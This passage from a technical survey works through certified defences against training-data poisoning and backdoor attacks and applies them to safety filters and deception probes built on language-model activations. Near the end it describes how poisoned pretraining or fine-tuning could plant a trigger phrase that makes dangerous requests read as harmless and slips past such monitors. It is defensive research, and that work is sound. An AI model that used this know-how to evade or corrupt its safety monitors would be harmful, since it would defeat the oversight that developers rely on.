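Each of these methods needed its own proof. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) gives a procedure for building the certificate from separate components. The developer draws a bag, adds noise to its features and labels, and can also add noise to the test input. The attacker may replace a limited number of training examples but cannot insert or delete any. There are separate limits on how far the attacker can change the features, the label and the test input.

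An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. For each outcome, it takes the ratio of the two probabilities and applies a convex function *f* that is zero when the ratio is 1. It then averages the results. Total variation distance is the case where *f*(*u*) = ½|*u* − 1|. Other choices of *f* give more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under one distribution than the other. Using several of these measures together constrains the attacker more than using total variation alone.

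The final calculation uses only the probabilities of the winner, the runner-up and everything else combined. Rose and Oprea search for the worst values these could take after an attack within the divergence limits. If the winner is still ahead at those values, its answer is certified.

The limits come from grouping the bags by how many poisoned examples they contain. With 10 poisoned examples in 1,000 and bags of 50, 60.5% of bags contain none, 30.6% contain one and 7.6% contain two. Suppose the attacker can move each poisoned example by at most one standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. The noise then hides much of the change, and the total variation distance is 0.38 for a bag with one poisoned example and 0.52 for a bag with two. The weighted average over all bags is 0.165, so the winner needs a lead of only 0.33.

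| Largest change to each poisoned example | Lead the winner needs |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation of the noise | 0.33 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.57 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.76 |
| Unlimited | 0.79 |

The benefit almost disappears at four standard deviations. Rose and Oprea saw the same pattern on MNIST with noise of 0.5. When the attacker was limited to a distance of 1, the certificate covered much larger attacks than plain bagging's did, but at a distance of 2 the two were nearly equal.

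Each MNIST experiment used 10,000 trained models and each CIFAR-10 experiment used 1,000, at 99.9% confidence. In one test, which involved telling 1s from 7s, the attacker could alter both the training images and the test image by a distance of 1. Certified accuracy was above 45% with 2% of the training images poisoned, whereas RAB gave no useful guarantee beyond 0.5%. At 2%, a bag of 100 images contains two poisoned ones on average, while RAB trains every model on all 260 poisoned images.

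The 45% is still a weak result. As Rosenfeld and colleagues note, a classifier that always gives the same answer is right about half the time on a two-class task, and no amount of poisoning can change its answer.

Adding noise to the labels improved on plain bagging only when there were two classes. In telling 1s from 7s, heavy noise on both images and labels produced certificates against poisoning of up to 3.5% of the dataset. Plain bagging with the same bags of 30 can never exceed 2.3%, even if every model gives the same answer. With ten classes, label noise made results worse overall, since the label is a model's only information about the right answer. Safety filters often have just two answers, so they may be among the better candidates for label noise.

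Plain bagging had the highest accuracy when there was no attack. It is also the better choice when the attacker can make large changes, because hiding those changes would take so much noise that the models could not learn. Rose and Oprea say they do not yet understand well how to balance smaller bags against more noise.

### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy was developed for publishing results from personal data without revealing whether any one person's record was included. A randomised training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and privacy is "pure" when δ is zero. This also limits poisoning, because an example that hardly affects the distribution of trained models cannot do much damage.

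Suppose a training procedure satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε, and its models give one answer with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. After *r* changes to the training data, the first answer's probability is at least 0.95e^(−*r*ε) and the second's is at most 0.05e^(*r*ε). The first answer is therefore guaranteed to remain more likely as long as *r* is below 1.47/ε, which gives a certified radius of 1 change at ε = 1 and 14 changes at ε = 0.1.

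That calculation is cautious because it assumes the two probabilities could reach their worst values independently. With only two answers, the winner stays the same as long as the rival's probability is below one half, which raises the limit to 2.30/ε. The radius becomes 2 at ε = 1 and 23 at ε = 0.1.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) used differential privacy to certify a model's expected accuracy over a whole test set, which leaves individual answers without a guarantee. When Jia and colleagues tested the method on the digits 1 and 7 with ε = 0.3, it certified nothing against 50 changes to the training data. Each change could multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^0.3, so 50 changes could multiply it by up to e^15, or more than three million.

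Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to individual answers using DP-SGD, the standard way to train neural networks with differential privacy. At each step, DP-SGD picks a random batch of examples and calculates how each one would adjust the model. It shrinks any adjustment above a set size, sums all the adjustments, and adds Gaussian noise to the total. No single example can then move the model far compared with the noise.

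Their proof contains an error, which *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) identified and corrected. The original proof assumed that a group of poisoned examples could move the total no further than one example could, but ten examples can move it ten times as far. The corrected proof therefore treats the noise as ten times weaker when there are ten changes.

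Saxena and colleagues also obtain stronger certificates by using the training procedure's full privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε, instead of a single pair of ε and δ. From the profile, they calculate the lowest probability the winner could have after an attack and the highest the runner-up could have. In the pure-privacy example, this gives the limit of 2.30/ε directly.

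For DP-SGD, the new analysis considers each mix of insertions and deletions separately. A budget of 10 changes means 11 cases, from 10 insertions and no deletions to no insertions and 10 deletions, and the certificate must hold in every case. This provably gives the best possible guarantee for any method that treats the model as a black box. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new analysis gave higher certified accuracy than the earlier one. More passes over the training data weakened the certificates, because each pass gives a poisoned example more chances to affect the model.

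### Attacks on both the training data and the input

An ordinary poisoning certificate guarantees only that the poisoned model answers a prompt containing a trigger as a clean model would, but the trigger might change the clean model's answer too. A joint certificate gives the stronger guarantee that the poisoned model's answer to the altered prompt is the same as the clean model's answer to the original prompt.

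Saxena and colleagues obtain joint certificates by adding noise to the test input as well as to training. They calculate a privacy profile for each source of randomness and combine the two numerically. The approach also works with partition aggregation if the developer thinks of the vote as picking one of the *N* shard models at random. An attack that reaches *R* shards has an *R*/*N* chance of having corrupted that model. If the model is clean, only the change to the input matters. The combined profile is therefore

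δ(ε) = *R*/*N* + (1 − *R*/*N*) × δ_input(ε).

At ε = 0, these profiles equal the total variation distance. Suppose an attacker reaches 5 of 100 shards, and the input noise leaves a distance of 0.2 between the original and altered inputs. The combined distance is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24, so the winner needs a lead of more than twice that, or 0.48. If the attacker leaves the input unchanged, the required lead falls to 0.10, which matches the ten votes by which five corrupted shard models can change the lead.

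The shard models need training only once, because the extra randomness is in the input. The guarantee requires a limit on the size of the trigger. Saxena and colleagues measured trigger size as a distance between images, and there is no obvious equivalent for a trigger phrase in a prompt.

### Why noise costs more on small datasets

In the DP-SGD experiments on CIFAR-10, Saxena and colleagues used batches of about 128 from 50,000 images and made eight passes over the data, or about 3,125 steps. The noise had a standard deviation of 3, where 1 is the largest adjustment one example can make. They found that training at this noise level behaves much like adding ordinary Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 divided by the chance that an example enters a batch. By that approximation, an answer that 95% of models give has a radius of about 34.

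With the same settings and only 1,000 examples, each example is 50 times as likely to enter any given batch. It still enters about eight batches over eight passes, but training adds noise in only about 62 steps instead of 3,125, so less noise builds up to hide the example's effect. The radius falls to about 4. Restoring it to 34 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 21. The useful signal would then be 50 times weaker relative to the noise than on CIFAR-10, in proportion to the smaller dataset. A good pretrained model helps because it leaves less to learn from the noisy steps.

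Bagging has a similar drawback, because smaller datasets require smaller bags. To certify against 10 replacements when all the models agree, a bag can hold at most 3,465 examples from a dataset of 50,000. The limit is 68 for a dataset of 1,000 and 6 for a dataset of 100.

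## Can the effect of poisoned data on a given learner be bounded directly?

Voting and added noise reduce the effect of each poisoned example, but they leave the developer with smaller shards, hundreds of models to train or a weaker signal. The developer can instead leave the training method unchanged and calculate how far an attacker could move its result. This calculation has to follow the learning algorithm in detail, so how well it works depends on the algorithm. It is difficult for deep networks and works best for simple classifiers, such as safety probes, that use features from a pretrained model.

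### Enclosing every model the attacker could produce

At each step of training a neural network, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how the error changes with each parameter (the gradient), and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a second calculation, run alongside training, that tracks a lower and an upper limit on the values any permitted attack could have given each parameter so far.

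Before training starts, the two limits are equal. At each step, the calculation bounds every example's gradient over the current range of parameters. It then widens the range to allow for an attacker altering whichever *n* examples in the batch would do the most damage. After the last step, it bounds the network's output on a test input over all parameter values within their ranges. If the winning class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no permitted attack can change the answer.

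A classifier with a single weight *w* is small enough to work through by hand. Each prompt has a feature *x*, which is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and a label *y* with the same two values. The classifier outputs *wx*, and training minimises half the squared error. The gradient for an example is (*wx* − *y*)*x*, which equals *w* − 1 if the label is correct and *w* + 1 if the attacker has flipped it. The batch holds ten examples, the attacker can flip one label, and each step subtracts half the average gradient from *w*.

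Training starts at *w* = 0. Without an attack, all ten gradients are −1 and *w* rises to 0.5. With one flipped label, the average gradient is −0.8 and *w* rises to 0.4. The range after one step is therefore 0.4 to 0.5, which is exact.

In the second step, the largest possible average gradient is −0.3, which occurs at *w* = 0.5 with one label flipped. The smallest is −0.6, which occurs at *w* = 0.4 with no label flipped. Subtracting half of the largest gradient from the lower limit gives 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, and subtracting half of the smallest from the upper limit gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. No attack can reach either value, because each combines a weight from one end of the range with a gradient from the other end.

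| Step | Weights an attack can really produce | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.75 to 0.94 | 0.44 to 1.25 |
| 6 | 0.79 to 0.98 | −0.15 to 1.93 |

The true range never becomes wider than 0.2, but the calculated range grows by more than half at every step. After six steps, the calculated range includes negative weights, which would reverse every answer. The certificate then fails, even though no attack could have brought the weight near zero.

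The range is even looser for networks with many parameters, because the calculation picks the worst *n* examples separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. The bounds also tend to weaken exponentially with the number of layers. Sosnin and colleagues often had to use larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual to get a meaningful guarantee.

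Their experiments used small networks or retrained only the last layers of larger ones. One network had a single layer of 50 neurons and predicted household electricity use. With batches of 10,000 examples, they bounded its error when an attacker could change the features of 100 examples per batch by up to 0.01 each. Making the network wider or deeper loosened the bound. They also retrained the last layers of a network that predicts steering angles for a self-driving car, assuming that an attacker could slightly alter hundreds of the recorded angles.

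The retinal-scan experiment most closely resembles adding safety training to an existing model. The starting model had been trained to distinguish normal scans from abnormal ones, but not on any scans of the rarest disease. Sosnin and colleagues retrained its 100-node final layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the starting model's accuracy until the attacker could flip about 600 labels per batch, or 20% of the scans showing the disease.

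These budgets apply to each batch rather than to the whole dataset. To cover five poisoned examples anywhere in the data, the developer has to allow for all five being in the same batch, and the calculation then assumes five in every batch. A dataset of 500 prompts can fit in one batch, which removes this mismatch. However, each poisoned example moves the parameters much further in a batch of 500 than in a batch of 6,000, because five examples are 1% of the smaller batch and less than 0.1% of the larger one.

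The width of the bounds also depends on the type of attack. On a toy problem with two classes, five flipped labels widened the bounds about as much as small feature changes to 200 examples. An attacker who can write whole examples could also create one with an arbitrarily large gradient, so no finite range would be wide enough. Against such an attacker, the developer has to change the training method by clipping the gradients, as in differentially private training.

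In a comparison on handwritten digits with label flips only, the method beat Rosenfeld and colleagues' randomized smoothing when the number of flips was small, but it never beat Levine and Feizi's vote of 3,000 models. It needs much less computation, though, because it typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training and produces a single model.

Later work tries to tighten the ranges. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) replace some of the interval arithmetic with mixed-integer programming, which searches for the best solution when some variables must be whole numbers. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) also uses this technique. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, the original ranges can become useless after only a few steps when there are many classes. Filters and probes usually have two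 classes, which is one of the easier cases for this method.

### Learning a safety boundary from simulated attacks

Engineers face a similar problem when they must prove that a robot will never enter a forbidden area. They often solve it without tracking every possible path, by finding a barrier, which is a function that is zero or negative where the robot starts and positive throughout the forbidden area. If no permitted movement can take the function from zero or below to above zero, the robot can never enter that area.

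Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to training in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*. The model's parameters take the place of the robot's position, and the forbidden area contains all parameter settings at which test accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount. Nobody can write down such a barrier for a real network, so the researchers train a second neural network to act as one, using examples from many simulated poisoned training runs, and then check it on new runs.

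The number of fresh runs determines the strength of the guarantee. To be 99.9% confident that at most 1% of runs break the barrier's conditions, the developer needs 688 runs with no violations. This would be practical for a probe that trains in seconds.

Taheri and Zamani (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, extend the method to training that is random. Their barrier starts at or below 1 − ρ, is at least 1 in the forbidden area, and does not rise on average at any step. The chance that training ends in the forbidden area is then at most 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.95, the final model has at least a 95% chance of being acceptable.

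These guarantees are weaker than they may appear. The 1% applies to runs drawn the same way as the simulated ones, but an attacker does not choose at random and may look for the rare attack that the simulations missed. Taheri and colleagues also consider only limited changes to features, with labels left intact, and they bound overall accuracy rather than the answer to a particular prompt. For all these reasons, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who writes new training prompts to change one dangerous answer.

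### Solving for the worst attack exactly

Some learning methods are simple enough to analyse without simulation or loose ranges. A support vector machine (SVM), for example, separates two classes with the widest margin it can find, and can use any suitable measure of similarity between examples, called a kernel. A set of equations identifies the solution to its training problem, so a single optimisation problem can include both the attacker's choices and the resulting training.

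*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses this to certify predictions against label flips. Its method, LabelCert, turns the combined problem into a mixed-integer program without approximation, so it finds the true radius rather than a lower bound. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) certifies predictions in a similar way against backdoors and against attackers who alter the features of training examples.

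Both methods also cover very wide neural networks, because these networks learn in the same way as an SVM with the neural tangent kernel. The match is exact only for infinitely wide networks. But the second method also works with other kernels, so a developer could apply it to a linear SVM trained on a language model's activations.

The drawback is that computing time can grow exponentially with the number of labelled examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues say LabelCert is practical for only a few hundred training examples. That is too few for standard image datasets, but many safety datasets are about that size.

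Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a much faster method for SVMs that penalise large weights heavily enough. Every training example then gets the same weight whatever its label, and the SVM classifies a new input by adding up the labels, each multiplied by its example's similarity to that input. The best attack is therefore to flip the most influential labels first.

Suppose a filter has eight training prompts. Five of them support the verdict "harmful" for a new request, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The other three oppose it, with similarities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. "Harmful" leads by 3.1 − 1.1 = 2.0. Flipping the first label moves 0.9 from one side to the other and cuts the lead by 1.8, to 0.2. Also flipping the second label reverses the verdict. No single flip can do this, so the radius is exactly 1.

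The same method works for ridge regression, which fits a linear function to the labels and penalises large weights. Like Rosenfeld and colleagues' least-squares classifier, it predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels:

*f*(*t*) = Σ *c*ᵢ(*t*) *y*ᵢ, where *c*(*t*) = (*Q* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *q*(*t*).

Here *Q* holds the similarities between the training examples, *q*(*t*) holds their similarities to the new input *t*, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With labels of 1 and −1, flipping label *i* changes the prediction by twice the size of *c*ᵢ(*t*). The developer sorts the labels by how much they support the current answer and counts how many flips are needed to reverse that answer.

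With this approach, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used one SVM trained on all the data to certify some CIFAR-10 photographs against up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. Levine and Feizi's voting method certified none against more than 500. When the task was to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, a single ridge regression still had a certified accuracy close to 80% at a poisoning budget where the best voting method's had fallen to zero.

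Ridge regression needs the similarity between every pair of training examples, which took too much computation for the experiments to cover all of CIFAR-10. A probe with 1,000 labels needs only a million similarities. The radius is also exact for the probe the developer uses, because a linear probe is not an approximation to a very wide network.

### Comparing a prompt with a few trusted-looking examples

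The exact methods above are strongest against flipped labels. Defending against an attacker who can write whole examples requires a different classifier. The oldest candidate is the nearest-neighbour rule, which takes a vote among the *k* labelled examples closest to the new input. One poisoned example can replace only one of these neighbours, so the radius is about half the winning label's lead, as in a vote over shards.

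*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) presents a certificate for few-shot classification, in which the developer has only a few labelled examples, or "shots", for each class. A pretrained model turns each example into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. For each class, FCert measures the distances from the new input to the class's examples, discards an equal number of the largest and smallest, and averages the rest. It then predicts the class with the smallest average.

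Suppose a prompt's distances from five "harmful" examples are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its distances from five "harmless" examples are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. FCert discards the two largest and two smallest distances in each class, which leaves 3 and 7, so it classifies the prompt as harmful. An attacker who replaces the nearest "harmful" example with a very distant one raises the 3 to 4, and replacing the two nearest raises it to 5. Replacing the two most distant "harmless" examples with very close ones lowers the 7 to 5.

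With two replacements in total, the attacker can leave the scores at 5 and 7, 4 and 6, or 3 and 5. "Harmful" wins each time, so the radius is 2. If the attacker can replace two examples in each class, the scores tie at 5 and the guarantee fails. Wang, Zou and Jia proved that their radius is the largest possible for this classifier, because some attack with one more poisoned example always changes the answer or creates a tie.

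The number of shots limits how many poisoned examples FCert can tolerate. With *K* examples per class, it can discard at most (*K* − 1)/2 from each end, rounded down, and an attacker who controls more than that can move the trimmed average as far as they like. The limit is two poisoned examples with five shots, four with ten and seven with fifteen.

Wang, Zou and Jia compared FCert with ordinary few-shot methods, including linear probes. They attacked the ordinary methods by altering training examples to have the test input's feature vector but the wrong label. FCert's guaranteed accuracy against every attack was higher than the other methods' measured accuracy under this one. They got the same result when classifying newsgroup posts by topic with text features from Google and OpenAI models, so the advantage is not limited to images.

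FCert uses only the examples, but the class names also carry information. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, use pretrained models that can compare an image with a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". Their method, LeFCert, adds a term based on the distance between the new input and the class name. It sets this term's weight using the distances between the examples and the name, which it also trims. An attacker who poisons the examples cannot change the name, so the text stabilises the score.

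The table shows certified accuracy with five classes and ten labelled examples per class. Tiered-ImageNet contains photographs, and CiteSeer contains research papers linked by citations. The attacker can replace up to the stated number of the 50 examples.

| Dataset | Method | No poisoning | 1 poisoned | 3 poisoned | 5 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered-ImageNet | Nearest neighbours | 82% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
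| Tiered-ImageNet | Vote over shards | 88% | 82% | 66% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% |
| CiteSeer | Nearest neighbours | 59% | 49% | 9% | 0% |
| CiteSeer | Vote over shards | 65% | 52% | 16% | 0% |
| CiteSeer | FCert | 53% | 47% | 19% | 0% |
| CiteSeer | LeFCert | 65% | 62% | 49% | 0% |

All four methods drop to zero at five poisoned examples, because five is half of a class. With fewer than five, the class names help a great deal. In a separate test on small photographs with four poisoned examples, LeFCert certified 90% of the answers and FCert certified 37%. The Tiered-ImageNet figures come from only 50 test images, so gaps of a few points mean little.

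Lai and colleagues can certify against poisoning of more than half of a class only by limiting how much the attacker can change each image. When the changes were small enough to be hard to see, a version of their method that adds noise and then removes it with an image generator certified 48% of Tiered-ImageNet answers against seven poisoned examples. This version took about an hour for a task that the basic version finished in under six seconds. This kind of limit has no clear equivalent when the attacker writes the text of a prompt.

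### What a safety probe could get from these methods

A linear probe that flags deception or unsafe content is a simple classifier on frozen features, so several of these certificates apply to it. The right one depends on how the developer fits the probe and what the attacker can change.

| Classifier on frozen features | Attacker can change | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Labels | Exact radius (Mohgaonkar and colleagues) |
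| Least squares with random label flips | Labels | Lower bound (Rosenfeld and colleagues) |
| SVM | Labels | Exact radius (LabelCert), fast with a heavy penalty |
| Logistic regression trained in gradient steps | Labels, or whole examples with clipping | Lower bound (Sosnin and colleagues) |
| Nearest neighbours or trimmed distances | Whole examples | Half of the smaller class at most |

Developers who pay contractors to label prompts written in-house have the easiest case. They can fit the probe by ridge regression and report an exact radius for each verdict with almost no extra computation.

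Logistic regression is also commonly used to fit probes, but its weights depend on the labels in a more complicated way, so the sorting method does not work. A standard argument from convex optimisation still gives a simple bound. Suppose the developer scales every activation vector to length 1 and adds to the average loss a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector. Flipping *r* of *n* labels then moves any prompt's score by at most *r*/(λ*n*), and replacing *r* whole examples moves it by at most 2*r*/(λ*n*).

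With 1,000 examples and λ = 0.01, each flipped label moves the score by at most 0.1. A prompt that the probe rates as 82% likely to be harmful has a score of about 1.5, so its radius is at least 14 flips or 7 replacements. With 100 examples, the same score guarantees a radius of only one flip or zero replacements. A larger λ increases the guaranteed radius for a given score but pulls all the scores towards zero.

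When an attacker can write whole examples, trimmed distances make better use of scarce data than shards do. Many of Wu and Wei's probes needed only slightly more than 32 labels. Splitting 32 labels into shards would reduce accuracy, but trimming could still withstand up to seven poisoned examples if the two classes are the same size. For Tyagi and Heimersheim's probes, trimming could withstand at most four poisoned examples when there are ten positive examples, one when there are three, and none when there are one or two, however many negative examples there are.

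These are upper limits, and a probe may fall well short of them because trimmed distances differ from a linear probe. A probe can use one useful direction among thousands in the activations, while a distance counts every direction, including those that reflect topic, length or language. A deceptive answer about tax may therefore be closer to an honest answer about tax than to a deceptive answer about medicine. A developer with some trusted data could first use it to find the useful direction, then measure distances only along it. Trimming can also protect an average, which makes it relevant to steering vectors.

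None of the experiments described here tested a probe for deception or unsafe content. FCert's newsgroup posts are the closest to safety data, and telling topics apart is probably easier than telling honest answers from dishonest ones. Running the ridge-regression certificate on an existing probe dataset would take little work and give a much better idea of the radii to expect.

The developer also has to prevent the attacker from influencing the rest of the procedure. As with shards, rescaling by statistics of the whole training set is a risk, because one extreme example can change every distance that FCert measures. A similar problem arises if the developer chooses which layer of the model to read using labels that an attacker could flip. The developer can avoid both problems by choosing the scaling and the layer with trusted data or fixing them in advance.

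### The pretrained model has to be clean

All the certificates for frozen features assume that the attacker has not tampered with the model that produces those features. Wang, Zou and Jia explicitly assume that a trusted company such as OpenAI, Meta or Google trained and supplied the model, and they leave compromised models to future work. LeFCert relies on a pretrained model for the features of both the class names and the examples.

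Wang, Zou and Jia acknowledge that attackers can poison a model's pretraining data, but note that targeted attacks of this kind change the features of only a few chosen inputs. This concerns them less because they want to guarantee accuracy over many inputs. That reasoning does not apply to safety, where an attacker may want to affect only a few chosen inputs.

Suppose someone poisons the pretraining data so that requests for nerve agents that contain a certain phrase produce activations similar to those of cooking questions. The developer then trains a probe on the model's activations for clean examples. The probe classifies a request with the phrase as harmless, possibly with a large certified radius, because its activations are close to those of the harmless examples and far from those of the harmful ones. The certificate is correct, since changing a few labelled examples would not alter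 the classification, but the calculation does not test whether the features are sound.

This assumption is especially hard to justify for probes that monitor a model for deception, because the developer does not fully trust the model that supplies the features. Fine-tuning can break the assumption even if pretraining was clean. If the developer fine-tunes the model on poisoned refusal examples and then fits a probe to its new activations, the attacker has influenced the features, and a certificate that counts changes to the probe's own labels does not cover that influence.

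A developer could instead feed the conversation to a separate, trusted model and fit the probe to that model's activations. This may work well for spotting unsafe content, which is visible in the text. It is less promising for detecting deception, because the separate model has no access to the internal state of the model that wrote the answer.

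## How many poisoned examples can any method tolerate when the dataset is small?

The certificates described so far all weaken as the dataset shrinks. A better method might tolerate more poisoning, or small datasets might contain too little information for any method to do so. Wang, Levine and Feizi argue for the second explanation in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022). They conjecture that if the best possible learner needs *n* clean examples to get an answer right, no method trained on *N* examples can tolerate more than about *N*/*n* poisoned ones.

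A learner is any procedure that turns a training set into a classifier. For a given input, let *n* be the smallest number of clean examples that some learner needs to give the correct label with at least a fixed probability, such as 75%. The conjecture is that an attacker who knows what clean data looks like can reduce any learner to guessing on that input by inserting or deleting, on average, at most a constant times *N*/*n* examples, where *N* is the size of the training set.

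The value of *n* depends on the input. A plain request for a nerve agent may take few examples to classify, so its classification could withstand more poisoning than that of a borderline question about pesticides.

Suppose a learner needs *n* = 100 examples to learn a task, and an attacker has poisoned 10 of the 1,000 available. A random sample of 100 then contains one poisoned example on average, and it will usually contain at least one.

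### Cases with a proof

Wang and colleagues prove the rule for a few simplified tasks. In one, instance memorisation, the label of one input doesn't help predict the label of any other, so the learner can only memorise. Suppose there are 100 possible prompts, each harmful or harmless, and every training example shows one of them at random. To be right about a particular prompt 75% of the time, the learner needs a 50% chance of having seen it, which takes 69 examples. In a dataset of 1,000, the prompt appears about ten times. If an attacker deletes those ten examples, the learner has to guess. The rule gives 1,000/69, or about 14, which is the same order of magnitude as ten.

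At the opposite extreme is bijection uncovering, where the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into *k* groups and needs labels only to find out which group is which. It needs on the order of *k* examples, and the attacker has to alter roughly 1/*k* of the data. With two groups, that is a large share of the dataset, whatever its size. Levine and Feizi's test with one label per shard came close to this case, which helps explain how their method could withstand flips of 46% of the labels.

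The remaining case has *k* classes, each a round cloud of points with an unknown centre. A number Δ between 0 and 1 measures how clearly an input belongs to one class, and it is small when the input is almost equally close to two centres. As Δ shrinks, the learner needs more examples, at least on the order of *k*/Δ, and the attacker needs to poison a smaller share of them, about Δ/*k*.

These proofs exclude learners that ignore their training data, because no amount of poisoning can change their answers.

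### Telling two worlds apart

A more general argument supports the conjecture. Two possible worlds can have different correct answers to the same prompt but only slightly different distributions of training examples, separated by a total variation distance of δ. To answer correctly in both worlds, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell them apart. An attacker can make a dataset from one world look exactly like a dataset from the other by changing δ*N* examples on average. If δ is 0.01, the learner needs at least on the order of 100 examples, and the attacker needs to change about 10 in every 1,000.

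This does not prove the conjecture for every task, because 1/δ is a minimum and the learner may need far more examples. Suppose annotators mark one kind of prompt as harmful 51% of the time, and the correct label is the majority view. A majority vote needs about 1,100 labels to be right three times in four. With 100,000 labels, *N*/*n* is about 90, but an attacker would have to flip about 1,000 labels to erase the majority. The ratio between these two numbers grows as the split approaches 50–50, so the rule can be much too pessimistic when labels are noisy.

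The conjecture also leaves the constant in front of *N*/*n* unspecified. A factor of three hardly matters when the number of poisoned examples tolerated is in the hundreds, but it can determine whether a small dataset tolerates one or none.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that the rule overstates the power of untargeted attacks, which aim to raise the overall error. Like certified accuracy, the rule considers each input separately, as if the attacker could choose a different attack for each one. It also assumes the attacker can alter existing examples, which can do much more damage than only adding new ones.

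They compare a certificate with real attacks on CIFAR-10. With 500 shards, voting certifies nothing once an attacker can change 0.5% of the data. The strongest untargeted attack they cite poisons 3% of the data and lowers an ordinary model's accuracy only from 95% to 81%. In their own tests on linear classifiers, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error by less than 4 percentage points on some pairs of digits but by more than 30 on the Enron emails. The objection is reasonable for overall accuracy, although a stronger attack may exist. It does little to reassure a developer worried about one dangerous request, because the conjecture describes attacks that target a single input.

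### What learning theory adds

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, prove limits for whole families of classifiers against an attacker who knows the test input and can replace a limited number of training examples. If that number grows more slowly than the dataset, any family that can be learned from clean data can also be learned from poisoned data, and its predictions can be certified. Their proof builds on Levine and Feizi's voting method. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, the error can approach 100% on some linear classification tasks.

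*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) shows that when some rule in the family fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is proportional to *d*η. Here η is the poisoned share of the data, and *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination. A linear classifier with five features and an adjustable threshold has a VC dimension of 6.

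For that classifier, ignoring the constant factor, poisoning one example in 1,000 lets an attacker force a mistake on about 0.6% of inputs, and poisoning one in 100 raises this to 6%. Reaching an error of ε from clean data takes roughly *n* = *d*/ε examples. To keep the error at ε under attack, a training set of *N* examples can contain at most about ε*N*/*d* poisoned ones. This equals *N*/*n*, the same form as the Lethal Dose Conjecture.

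These are worst cases over all possible data. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has a VC dimension of 4,097, so the formula gives no guarantee for a dataset of 1,000 examples, even if only one is poisoned. Yet Wu and Wei's probes learned many tasks from a few dozen labels, because a pretrained model's activations are far better organised than the worst case. The theory therefore does not give a realistic *n* for a particular safety dataset.

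Safety labels are also often disputed, so there may be no rule that fits them perfectly. Suppose annotators split almost evenly on a type of prompt. A deterministic learner switches from "harmless" to "harmful" at some count of "harmful" labels, and in a balanced sample the count is usually close to that point. An attacker who knows which answer the developer wants can push the count to the wrong side with relatively few changes. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has this kind of weakness.

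*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that randomness helps. Its learner picks a rule at random, favouring rules that make fewer training errors, so its answer changes gradually instead of switching at a threshold. The best achievable extra error is then about √(*d*η), apart from logarithmic factors. For the classifier with five features, one poisoned example in 1,000 adds about 8 percentage points of error when labels are disputed, compared with 0.6 when they are clear-cut, so a small dataset with disputed labels is much harder to protect.

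An ordinary learner, which picks the rule with the fewest training errors, can be easy to defeat even if the attacker does not target a particular input. According to *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), poisoning a share of the data slightly above half the permitted error rate can be enough to defeat it in the worst case. If a developer can accept errors on 2% of inputs, that share is just over 1%, or six examples in a dataset of 500.

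### What voting can reach

Under Wang and Feizi's rule of thumb, *N* examples support *N*/*n* shards, so a unanimous vote has a radius of *N*/(2*n*). If the conjecture is right, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The table assumes that ties go to the original winner.

| Dataset size *N* | Examples per model *n* | Shards | Radius if all agree | Radius if one in five disagrees |
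|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 200 | 100 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 30 |

A dataset of 200 examples can tolerate more poisoned examples than one of 1,000 if its task takes a tenth as many examples to learn. For a small dataset, reducing *n*, the number of examples needed to learn the task, may be the most practical way to get a larger certified radius.

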